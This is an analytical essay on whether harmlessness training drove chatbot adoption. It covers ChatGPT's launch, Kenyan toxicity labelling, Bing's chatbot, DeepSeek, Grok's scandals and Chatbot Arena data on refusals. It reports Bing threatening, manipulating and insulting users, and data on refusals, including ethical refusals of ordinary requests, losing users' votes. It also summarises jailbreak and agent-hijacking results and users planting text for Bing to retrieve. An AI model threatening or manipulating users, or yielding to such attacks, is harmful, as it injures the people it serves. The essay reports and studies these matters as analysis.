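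Its main example was InstructGPT, which OpenAI said it had developed to make progress on long-term alignment and not for commercial reasons. Developers overwhelmingly preferred it to GPT-3. OpenAI said this was because customers like models that stay on task, understand what they want, and are less likely to produce harmful or incorrect output. Here OpenAI credits safety research with helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy together, so the example is weak evidence for step 4, the claim that the benefit came from harmlessness and not from helpfulness.

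OpenAI qualified its argument by saying it expected that more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align, which would delay profits, and that it would invest in safety even when this conflicted with commercial usefulness. These admissions make the post more credible, but it is still better evidence of which restraints OpenAI used than of how much each one mattered.

### Labelling toxic text in Kenya

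While OpenAI was opening up GPT-3, it was paying for a better way to detect toxic text. Perrigo (2023) investigated the project for Time in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four workers. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya. About three dozen workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed that their work contributed to a detector it later built into ChatGPT and helped remove toxic text from training data.

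The companies disputed some of the details.

| | According to documents and workers | According to the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the contracts | About $200,000 for three contracts signed in late 2021 | About $150,000, because the work ended early (OpenAI) |
| Workers' pay per hour, after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 (Sama) |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 (Sama) |
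| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful | Individual and group sessions available at any time (Sama) |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said the rate also had to cover managers, benefits and other costs. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. All four workers told Perrigo the work had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading about the sexual abuse of an animal in front of a child.

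Sama cancelled its contracts with OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, and delivered its last labels in March. Sama said OpenAI had asked for illegal images in a separate project, and OpenAI called the request a miscommunication. Workers said their managers had told them the reason was a critical Time article about Sama's work for Facebook.

Perrigo argues that the labelling was vital to OpenAI because GPT-3's racist and sexist output made it hard to sell, and only an additional safety system could make a chatbot suitable for everyday use. If this is right, it supports step 1 and probably step 2. But that safety system is a moderation filter, which is a substitute for harmlessness training. Perrigo also exaggerates by calling GPT-3 hard to sell without specifying the buyers, since tens of thousands of developers were using OpenAI's platform by the time the labelling began.

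The filter's labels were cheap, partly because the workers who produced them earned so little. At $12.50 an hour, $150,000 pays for 12,000 hours, or about six people working full-time for a year. Any serious competitor could have afforded that, so a lack of labelled data would probably not have delayed a filtered chatbot for long.

### The decision to release ChatGPT

*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), published by MIT Technology Review in March 2023, is the most detailed early account of ChatGPT's launch. Heaven interviewed John Schulman; Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team; the policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal; and the scientist Liam Fedus. They said OpenAI had made ChatGPT in much the same way as InstructGPT, with some conversational data added, and had judged it by the standard it used for earlier models.

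OpenAI applied that standard by comparing ChatGPT with existing models. Agarwal said the team did not consider ChatGPT a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already in use and they knew it was "already safe enough". Staff and outside groups tried to get unwanted outputs from ChatGPT and found some, but GPT-3.5 could produce them all too. Schulman's greatest concern was factual errors. OpenAI's limited tests suggested that ChatGPT was a bit more factual and safe than other models, which was enough for the company to go ahead. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in an interview published by The Post-Journal (2023) that OpenAI felt it understood the model's limitations because customers had been using the technology through the API for months.

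A weakness of the comparison was that earlier customers were developers who had accepted OpenAI's rules, whereas ChatGPT was open to anyone with an account. A model that is safe enough for developers may not be safe enough for the public. OpenAI was now releasing the kind of open-ended product that had worried it most in 2020, with little sense that this was a major step. Its experience with the API had evidently made it less worried.

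Agarwal also said that ChatGPT "just automatically learned refusal behavior" from training on people's preferences, but the refusals were less accidental than this suggests. Leike told Heaven that OpenAI wanted the model to be helpful, truthful and nontoxic, and that it had to refuse when users asked for something it was not supposed to do. People compared replies with these aims in mind, and OpenAI combined all their judgements in one training run. The training therefore included harmlessness training, although not as a separate project. The habit of saying "As a language model trained by OpenAI" did emerge without explicit instructions, as the people ranking replies happened to like the phrase.

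If harmlessness training could be part of the same process as helpfulness training, it added little work to making an assistant. To build ChatGPT without it, OpenAI would have had to tell the people ranking replies to ignore toxicity, which no company planning a public release had an obvious reason to do. This fits Christiano's view that product teams would have done the same work anyway. OpenAI apparently never considered releasing ChatGPT without harmlessness training, which makes it harder to learn from its decision whether the training was necessary.

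None of the four credited refusals or politeness for ChatGPT's popularity. Fedus thought the conversational data had made a big difference. Schulman said ChatGPT was no more capable than its predecessors on standard benchmarks but was easier to use and better at working out what people wanted. Leike mentioned the chat interface and the model's attempts to be helpful, but said the team did not really understand why it had spread so fast. These answers are evidence against step 4, though a product can need a quality to reach the market even if that quality is not what attracts people.

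### Later accounts of the launch

Accounts published since 2023 make the decision look even more casual. According to Lenny's Newsletter, OpenAI decided to ship ChatGPT ten days before Sam Altman announced it in a tweet. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told BG2Pod that OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a demonstration and planned to wind it down after a month.

That plan matters for step 2. A company risks less by releasing a demonstration for a month than by committing to a permanent product, so OpenAI had less reason to hold back an offensive chatbot. But if ChatGPT had become an embarrassment in its first weeks, OpenAI could easily have ended it by keeping to the original plan. OpenAI turned the demonstration into a product because it was popular, and we don't know whether it would have done so if ChatGPT had also caused a scandal like Tay's.

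People inside OpenAI seem to have doubted mainly whether anyone would find ChatGPT useful. On an OpenAI podcast (2025), Mark Chen, its chief research officer, recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions the night before the launch. Sutskever found only about five of the answers acceptable, and the company had to decide whether to go ahead. Turley remembered people asking whether two more weeks of training would improve the model. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded in 2026, Brockman said that OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to test ChatGPT before its release. He had seen the launch mainly as a way to test the company's computer systems before it released GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022.

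All these people spoke after the release had succeeded, and they may have exaggerated their surprise because it makes a good anecdote. But their accounts agree with the interviews from 2023, when Schulman already named factual errors as the main worry. They also give OpenAI's safety work less credit than the company does in its official posts, and a company has little reason to invent that.

OpenAI held GPT-4 back for roughly six months after training it, and said at its release that the company had spent the time making the model safer. Caution may therefore have delayed GPT-4 more than ChatGPT. Brockman had thought from the start that GPT-4 would change the world, so the company took more care with it than with ChatGPT.

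OpenAI launched ChatGPT without needing approval from everyone responsible for safety. The launch was so quiet that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023). Staff who did know bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it reached a million users within five days.

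OpenAI did not consult its board either, according to two former members whose testimony came out in 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Helen Toner testified that the board learned of the launch from social media, the Daily Journal reports. Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of any communication with it before the release, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Neither witness was neutral. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the case was about whether the company had betrayed its nonprofit mission. If the board knew nothing about the launch, it can't have made harmlessness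 a condition for going ahead.

Schulman's standard was low, but it still required ChatGPT to be better than existing models in factuality and other aspects of safety. A chatbot that insulted ordinary users would presumably have failed. ChatGPT passed easily enough that its makers worried about other things, perhaps because the training had already dealt with the worst safety problems.

### Growth despite failed refusals

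Users began getting around ChatGPT's restraints within days, prompting it to write songs about God's love for rapist priests and code for stealing credit card numbers. Agarwal told Heaven that ChatGPT was very good at refusing bad requests, but that it was quite easy to write prompts that stopped it from refusing. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander concluded that the world's leading AI companies could not control their AIs.

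People kept signing up for ChatGPT anyway, and Futurism reported an estimate of 100 million users after two months. By March 2023, OpenAI had also signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft and an alliance with the consultancy Bain, which planned to use OpenAI's models in marketing for Coca-Cola and other clients. Large companies with reputations to protect were evidently willing to accept a model whose restraints sometimes failed.

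Agarwal said people had to use convoluted methods to get ChatGPT to say something bad, so the failures had not surprised the company. The failures may also have been less damaging because readers could see that the user had tried to cause them. By contrast, many of Tay's users only had to type "repeat after me". ChatGPT's growth therefore shows that a mass-market chatbot didn't need reliable refusals, but it doesn't show how the public would have reacted to a chatbot that offended people without being provoked.

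OpenAI fixed problems with ChatGPT while people were using it. Staff collected the worst examples, discussed how to fix them, and added successful attacks to the data used to train and test later models. They also used one chatbot to attack another and trained the second to resist. Much of ChatGPT's harmlessness training came after its release, and some of it depended on millions of users looking for faults. This weakens even the claim that an offensive chatbot would have delayed the mass market, as long as the company was willing to keep it online while fixing it.

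### Google's caution

In December 2022, CNBC reported that Google employees had asked at a company meeting whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would hurt it more, because people trusted its answers. Dean said the risk to its reputation made Google move more cautiously than a small start-up. This fits the narrower version of the claim, which covers only companies with a reputation to protect. But the executives were talking largely about false information, and teaching a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't fix that. Google had already given LaMDA harmlessness training and still hadn't released a rival to ChatGPT, so that training was not enough for Google to go ahead. The executives also had a motive to describe the delay as caution, because a competitor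 had just overtaken them.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking into computer systems than earlier models. Selected organisations could use it to secure their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic said in its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that new safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model.

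The safeguard Anthropic described works more like a filter than like harmlessness training, and it resembles the arrangement Latitude and OpenAI made for AI Dungeon five years earlier. But Anthropic also trains its models to refuse harmful requests, so Fable 5, like ChatGPT, had both kinds of restraint.

The parallel with ChatGPT is also loose, because Anthropic was worried about people using Mythos to break into computers, not about offensive remarks. A company might release a rude chatbot and apologise later, but it can't undo the harm from a serious attack, so the case for restraint before release is stronger for Mythos than it was for ChatGPT.

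Anthropic also stood to gain from the story it told, since announcing that a model is too dangerous to release advertises its power, and announcing new safeguards makes it easier to sell a similar model soon afterwards. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June 2026. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better Mythos was in practice at finding them. Anthropic's caution therefore had some basis. It also delayed the company little, since a model of the same class was on general sale about two months later.

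## Chatbots released with weak restraints since 2023

Since ChatGPT's success, Microsoft, the Chinese company DeepSeek and Elon Musk's company xAI have released chatbots that misbehaved in public or were easy to misuse. These products test step 2, the claim that offensive output would have prevented a chatbot's release or forced its withdrawal. All three stayed on the market, but each had some restraints and was released after ChatGPT had shown that millions of people wanted a chatbot.

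### Bing Chat

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. It could search the web as it answered, and it sometimes called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for it. Microsoft let people in gradually from a waiting list, which more than a million joined within two days.

*AI #1*, by the blogger thezvi, collects many of the conversations that followed. Bing told a user who had published its confidential rules that the rules were more important than not harming him. It told another user that it did not care whether they were dead or alive. It declared its love for a New York Times reporter and insisted that the reporter's marriage was unhappy. It compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

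Some of these users had deliberately elicited these responses. The New York Times reporter, for instance, had asked Bing to describe its "shadow self" and what destructive acts might satisfy it. But another user only asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone had a virus, and said the user had not been a good user. Users mostly had to engineer ChatGPT's early failures, so Bing is better evidence for step 1, the claim that an unrestrained chatbot would have offended visibly and often.

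Bing also had a filter, but it removed text only after displaying it. Several users read a threat or a list of destructive acts before a stock apology replaced it, and some took screenshots in time. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, found it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed the guardrails that worked reasonably well in ChatGPT.

Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited Bing users to five messages per conversation and 50 per day. It also restricted Bing from talking about itself. Microsoft had noticed that Bing tended to go wrong in conversations of 15 or more questions, and said that only about 1% of conversations had more than 50 messages. A short limit could therefore prevent much of the worst behaviour while affecting few people who wanted a quick answer. The limit was worse for anyone doing real research, because they had to start again without the context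 after five messages. thezvi suspected that the daily limit was also meant to cut costs, and reported that many users were upset at losing something they had enjoyed. Microsoft began to relax the limits within days, and by June it allowed 30 messages per conversation and 300 per day.

The scandal did no visible damage to Bing's audience. On 8 March, Microsoft announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, with "a little bit of boost" from the new chatbot. About a third of the preview's daily users were using the chatbot each day. By early May, when Microsoft dropped the waiting list, users had held more than half a billion chats. But the chatbot drew few people away from Google. StatCounter, a web analytics firm, put Bing's share of worldwide searches at about 3.4% at the end of 2023, less than one percentage point higher than before ChatGPT. Microsoft renamed the chatbot Copilot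 in November 2023. In July 2025 it said that its Copilot apps, including those for businesses, had more than 100 million monthly users. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at around the same time.

### Was Bing a test of doing without RLHF?

Habryka, who thought RLHF had been decisive for ChatGPT, called Bing "economically unviable" in February 2023. He took it as evidence of what happens when a company uses the next best method. This depended on a guess by Gwern, which thezvi quotes at length. Gwern supposed that Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF. There were three main reasons for the guess:

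- Bing repeated itself in the way base models do, and behaved nothing like ChatGPT.
- OpenAI and Microsoft shared as little as possible, so Microsoft had probably received the model without OpenAI's training data or RLHF software.
- Nobody could have rebuilt all that and connected it to a search engine in the two and a half months since ChatGPT came out.

Gwern was right that Bing had been running on a version of GPT-4, which Microsoft confirmed on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released the model. The argument from timing is weaker than it looked, because Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft executive, wrote that OpenAI had shared the model with the company in the summer of 2022. Gwern also mentioned reports that users in India had encountered a badly behaved prototype that November, before ChatGPT's launch. Gwern's guess about RLHF remains unconfirmed, because Microsoft has not published enough about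 the training to show whether it was used.

Even if Gwern was right about RLHF, Bing would be a poor test of supervised fine-tuning. Another participant pointed out that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA also lacked RLHF but did not repeat themselves as Bing did, which suggests that Microsoft's training was poor even for supervised fine-tuning. Habryka thought bad data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. Bing also searched the web, and the pages it retrieved became part of its prompt. Articles about its hostility could therefore influence its next conversation, and users deliberately planted text for it to find. ChatGPT did not have this weakness at the time.

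Habryka predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix Bing, and was willing to bet that if the company tried only more supervised training, Bing's failures would remain substantially worse than ChatGPT's. Microsoft has not disclosed what training it did next, so nobody can settle either prediction. But its first repair was to limit the length of conversations, which required no training. This counts against step 3, the claim that no substitute would have been enough, although a limit of five messages would have seriously handicapped a general assistant.

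"Economically unviable" was a wrong forecast of what Microsoft would do with the product, but it may have been a fair description of the version Microsoft launched, since the company changed that version after only ten days.

The contrast with Tay is more informative. Under Satya Nadella, Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours in 2016 but kept Bing going through a scandal in 2023. Gwern attributed the decision to keep Bing going to intense pressure from Nadella, who saw a chance to take search advertising from Google. This supports Christiano's view that earlier chatbots failed largely because they were weak, since Microsoft had far more to gain from defending Bing than Tay. Bing also had the advantage of replying in private, so its outbursts did not appear on a public network under Microsoft's name unless users published them.

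### DeepSeek

People who wanted harmful answers from DeepSeek's chatbot could get them easily, though it caused no comparable scandal over insults or threats. The company released its reasoning model R1 and a free app on 20 January 2025. A week later it was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, ahead of ChatGPT. Appfigures, which tracks app stores, counted 16 million downloads in the first 18 days, compared with 9 million for ChatGPT's app over the same period after its launch. The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek, because ChatGPT had been available on the web for months before OpenAI released an app. DeepSeek attracted people because its model was free and performed about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time.

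DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a final stage of reinforcement learning for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It reports that R1 did worse than an older DeepSeek model on a Chinese test of factual knowledge because safety training made it decline some questions. The DeepSeek app also refused to discuss subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

These refusals were easy to get around. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. When testers used a common method of evading refusals, the most secure of these models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. As agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions designed to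 divert them from the user's task.

The centre belongs to a government that regards DeepSeek as a rival, so it had a motive to look for faults. But researchers at the network equipment company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had got similar results in January. All 50 of their harmful prompts succeeded against R1, compared with 86% against GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and 96% against a large model from Meta. Weak resistance to determined users was therefore common among popular models, and DeepSeek was an extreme case.

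Many governments and companies restricted DeepSeek, but mostly for reasons unrelated to harmful replies.

| Who | Restriction | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority (January 2025) | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Privacy |
| Taiwan (January 2025) | Banned use by government departments | Security |
| Australia (February 2025) | Banned the app from government devices | Security |
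| South Korea's privacy regulator (February 2025) | Suspended new downloads for about two months | Privacy |
| Berlin's data protection commissioner (June 2025) | Reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful | Transfers of data to China |
| Microsoft (disclosed in May 2025) | Barred its employees from using the app | Data security and Chinese propaganda |

Microsoft's worry about propaganda concerns what the chatbot says, as does an investigation that Italy's competition authority opened in June 2025 because it thought DeepSeek had not warned users clearly enough about false answers. But training a model to refuse harmful requests would not have satisfied either organization. Microsoft had tested R1 for safety and was offering it to customers through its own cloud service, so it evidently objected more to an app that sent data to China than to the model itself.

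The research firm QuestMobile estimated that DeepSeek's app still had about 145 million monthly users in China in September 2025, although ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had overtaken it by then. The American evaluation reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Weak refusals did not keep DeepSeek out of the mass market, though we can't tell how many more users it would have had with stronger ones.

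This has limited bearing on step 2, because most users never see this kind of weakness. Someone who asks for help with homework gets the same answer whether or not the model would help a criminal. DeepSeek's success, like ChatGPT's early growth before it, suggests that the public does not demand strong resistance to misuse. It is weak evidence of how people would respond to a chatbot that insulted them.

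### Grok and the posts of July 2025

Grok is a better test because xAI reduced its restraints on purpose and its failures were public. Business Insider describes a deliberately provocative product, with a flirtatious female avatar that could strip on command, "sexy" and "unhinged" modes, and a "spicy" setting for images and videos. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told the publication that a company without a hard line against unpleasant material faces more grey areas, which make it harder to distinguish illegal sexual content from the rest. Grok did have some harmlessness training and filters, as Nielsen noted. But Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that assesses media for families, called its guardrails weak and said it frequently produced sexual and violent material.

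Grok is also the nearest modern equivalent of Tay. Besides chatting privately, it replies to people publicly on X, formerly Twitter. On 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler in several of these replies, repeated anti-Semitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text on X. Four days later it apologised and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. According to the company, the update contained old instructions telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok had consequently echoed extremist posts by users. xAI said that the underlying language model was not at fault, and it removed the instructions.

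If xAI's account is right, a few sentences of written instructions were enough to override whatever harmlessness training Grok had. Removing those instructions was a quick fix, as deleting the "repeat after me" rule might have been for Tay. The episode therefore supports step 1 only with a qualification. Grok offended visibly and often for less than a day because xAI had in effect told it to, and it had not behaved this badly for most of the preceding months.

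xAI's business did not suffer in any obvious way. The company launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after the worst posts. Appfigures estimated that Grok's daily revenue from Apple's store rose from $99,000 just before the launch to $419,000 on 11 July. The new model and a more expensive subscription probably caused most of this increase, but the scandal evidently didn't cancel it out.

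On 14 July, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Wired reported that xAI did lose a planned agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, because of the posts, but that the White House later told the agency to add Grok. In September the agency announced that each department could use Grok for 18 months for 42 cents. At that price, the agreement was worth more to xAI as a sign of approval than as income. The posts thus seem to have delayed a deal with one customer by about two months, and Musk's political connections may have shortened the delay.

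### The sexualised images

The next scandal was much worse. *The Washington Post* found that xAI had loosened its restrictions on sexual material to attract users, despite internal warnings about the legal and ethical risks. Its report, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, draws on documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Musk had been promoting a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which counted the time people spent talking to Grok.

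Grok could also edit photographs posted on X. A press article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) dates the surge of interest to 31 December 2025, when Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then asked Grok to undress women and girls in photographs, and the results appeared publicly on X. According to The Independent, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has long criticised Musk, estimated that Grok produced more than 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 25,000 involving children. That is about 190 images a minute, nearly twice the rate at which Tay had posted tweets of any kind.

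In early January, xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. About a week later, it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. These measures only partly worked. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that Grok still sexualised images of people when Reuters tested it in February. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Grok's website was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women months after xAI's promises. The material disappeared after journalists asked about it.

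The Grok episode is less relevant to ChatGPT in 2022 than its scale suggests, because it concerned images and ChatGPT produced only text at its launch. A realistic sexual image of an identifiable woman or child directly injures that person and is often illegal, whereas an insulting sentence embarrasses the company whose chatbot writes it. The reaction to Grok's images is therefore a poor guide to how the public and the authorities would have treated a foul-mouthed text chatbot. If anything, a product that survived that reaction should have been able to survive rude text in otherwise similar circumstances.

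### Grok's commercial record

Those circumstances were unusual. xAI merged with X in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX then had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public. Its *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, reports on an "AI segment" that combines Grok, X and SpaceX's computing business. All changes below are relative to the same period a year earlier.

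| AI segment | 2025, with the anti-Semitic posts in July | First quarter of 2026, with the image scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $3,201 million, up 22% | $818 million, up 12.5% |
| X and Grok subscriptions | Up $365 million | Up $177 million |
| Advertising | Up $116 million | Down $100 million |
| Legal expenses | Up $189 million | Up $33 million |
| Operating loss | $6,355 million | $2,469 million |

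Subscriptions grew during both scandals, apparently faster during the second. An increase of $365 million over a year averages about $91 million per quarter, roughly half the increase in the first quarter of 2026. xAI had put image generation on X behind a paywall in January, so some of the new subscribers may have paid to make such images. The figures also combine X's subscriptions with Grok's, so they don't measure how many people were paying for the chatbot itself.

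We would expect companies that fear scandal to advertise less, and advertising did fall in the quarter of the image scandal. SpaceX attributes the fall to a rebuild of its advertising system that briefly disrupted sales. That could be true, although a company about to sell shares has a reason to prefer that explanation to one in which advertisers left over the images. Advertising had increased in 2025 despite the "MechaHitler" posts, and Fortune (2026) reports that it grew again in the second quarter of 2026. If advertisers did leave because of the images, many seem to have come back quickly. The increases started from a low base. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) notes that the whole segment's revenue of $818 million was about a third less than Twitter alone had once made in a quarter.

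The number of users did not collapse either. Social Media Today put X's monthly users at 520 million in December 2025 and 550 million in March 2026. According to Chowdhry, in *SpaceX*, about 117 million people used Grok in March, and roughly 1.9 million were paying for premium access. (Chowdhry also gives $365 million as total subscription revenue, but the prospectus gives that figure as the increase in subscription revenue.) In January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the network's history after a four-day surge. He did not mention the images. American forces had also captured Venezuela's president on 3 January, which would have brought people to X anyway.

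Grok's use later declined, though only slightly by one measure. Sensor Tower estimated that its monthly users fell by 5% between the first quarter of 2026 and April and May, as Barchart (2026) reports. Downloads in those two months were 22% lower than a year earlier. The scandal may have contributed, but so may xAI's restrictions on images, competition from better models or fading novelty. A 5% loss is also much less serious than what happened to Tay, which Microsoft withdrew within a day of its release.

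Later revenue figures don't show how popular Grok is. The AI segment's revenue rose to $2.6 billion in the second quarter, mostly because Google and Anthropic were paying to use SpaceX's computers, according to Fortune. In the third quarter, revenue reached $7.6 billion, which Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes to computing leases, the acquisition of the programming company Cursor, and Grok.

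### What people were using Grok for

In June 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that sexual uses accounted for well over half of Grok's traffic. *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think* (Bell, 2026) was one of several articles that covered the report. These uses included pornographic images and videos as well as adult role-play. According to Herald Business, even Grok's coding model received a significant share of requests for pornographic or nude images, apparently because it was cheaper than the general model. The reliance on adult content had also caused friction among xAI's staff.

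The figure is an estimate by two people who had recently worked at xAI, and it describes traffic rather than users or revenue. A person who makes 50 versions of one picture generates far more traffic than someone who asks one question about a tax form. Most of Grok's users could therefore have been using it for ordinary purposes even if most of its traffic was sexual.

Still, if the estimate is roughly right, weak restraints were a large part of Grok's appeal, and people do not simply avoid such products. But it would also mean that Grok succeeded partly by supplying sexual material that its main competitors refused to produce, which is a different business from providing a general assistant for schools, offices and families. The blogger John Gruber (2026) thought that pornography might be a sustainable business for xAI, but not the one SpaceX's investors believed they were buying.

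Gizmodo reports that SpaceX's prospectus warned investors about the regulatory and reputational risks of the "spicy" and "unhinged" modes. The Star describes a further warning that the company could lose access to some markets because of investigations into abusive images. An automatically generated summary in the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) mentions more than $500 million set aside for possible litigation losses, which is more than half of the AI segment's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX still sold its shares that summer.

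In *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, Hall (2026) took the view that by August SpaceX's AI business seemed to be repairing Grok's reputation. It had bought Cursor and released a new product, Grok Bot. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Musk said in October that Grok Bot would use whichever model was likely to give the best result, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The least restrained of the large chatbot brands was thus going to rely partly on a competitor known for its harmlessness training. Musk's stated reason was quality, so this is not evidence that customers had demanded a more polite product.

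The legal consequences were still growing at the end of the year, though Grok remained on sale. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported on 1 December that the state had sued Musk and his companies over sexual images of real children.

### Why a first product might not have survived

Few companies could have survived doing what xAI did. Its AI segment lost almost two dollars for every dollar of revenue in 2025, and lenders and investors who trusted Musk covered the losses. xAI also controlled X, its main way of reaching the public. An independent start-up whose chatbot had praised Hitler on another company's social network might have lost its account, but X was unlikely to remove Grok. Microsoft had similar advantages with Bing, since it owned the search engine and could afford the losses. OpenAI had no platform of its own in 2022 and depended on Microsoft for money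 and computing power.

Timing matters even more. When a chatbot misbehaves, its owner has to weigh the damage against what the product might eventually earn. In simple terms, the owner keeps the chatbot if

*pV* > *D*,

where *V* is the value of a successful chatbot, *p* the probability that this one will succeed, and *D* the expected damage from keeping it online. Suppose, with invented figures, that success is worth $5 billion and the damage would be $500 million. If nobody has ever sold a popular general assistant, managers may put the chance of success at 5%. The expected value is then $250 million, and they withdraw the chatbot. Once a competitor has attracted 100 million users, they may raise their estimate to 40%. The expected value becomes $2 billion, and they keep it. The chatbot and the scandal are the same in both cases. What has changed is the evidence that people want the product.

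In November 2022, OpenAI saw ChatGPT as a temporary demonstration. Microsoft was in a different position in February 2023, so we can't infer from its decision to keep Bing's chatbot what OpenAI would have done with an equally hostile ChatGPT.

A scandal also does different damage once a market exists. By 2025, hundreds of millions of people had used a chatbot that was usually polite, so they could blame Grok's anti-Semitism on Grok rather than on chatbots in general. Most people had no such experience in 2022, and a hostile ChatGPT might have confirmed the view, which many had formed after Tay, that chatbots of this kind could not be trusted. Investors and business customers might have concluded the same. Grok could also specialise in users whom other chatbots turned away, which was possible only because those chatbots had restraints.

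A first product would also have had some advantages. Bing's users could go back to Google or ChatGPT if it annoyed them, and Grok's could switch to several better-behaved competitors. In 2022, people annoyed by a less restrained ChatGPT would have had no comparable assistant to switch to, and many might have tolerated its behavior. Novelty also helped Bing. The Verge called it an "emotionally manipulative liar" in a headline, and added that people loved it. If a first product had been useful or entertaining enough, demand could have become obvious before its owner withdrew it. ChatGPT grew so quickly that OpenAI would have had little time to give up on it.

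## Studies of what users want

Grok's users chose an unusually permissive chatbot, so their tastes are a poor guide to everyone else's. Studies of how people respond to refusals from more ordinary chatbots bear on step 4, the claim that the benefit came from harmlessness and not from helpfulness. If people dislike refusals, harmlessness training can't have attracted users by making chatbots refuse their requests. It could still have helped by preventing offensive replies that users hadn't asked for, or by reassuring parents, employers and others who decide whether a chatbot is acceptable.

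### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models, and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 single-prompt comparisons from the site. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest. The classifier was right on 88% of the labelled replies set aside for testing.

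Pasch separated ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as saying the model can't look up today's gold price. Some replies expressed an ethical or technical reservation but still attempted the task.

| Kind of reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
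| Answer with an ethical reservation | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical reservation | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |

Some models might have lost for other reasons, so Pasch adjusted for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their replies. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a technical refusal. Pasch suggests that people find ethical refusals patronising. Another possibility is that technical refusals competed against weaker replies. When one model declines to give the gold price because it lacks current data, the other may give a price that is obviously out of date.

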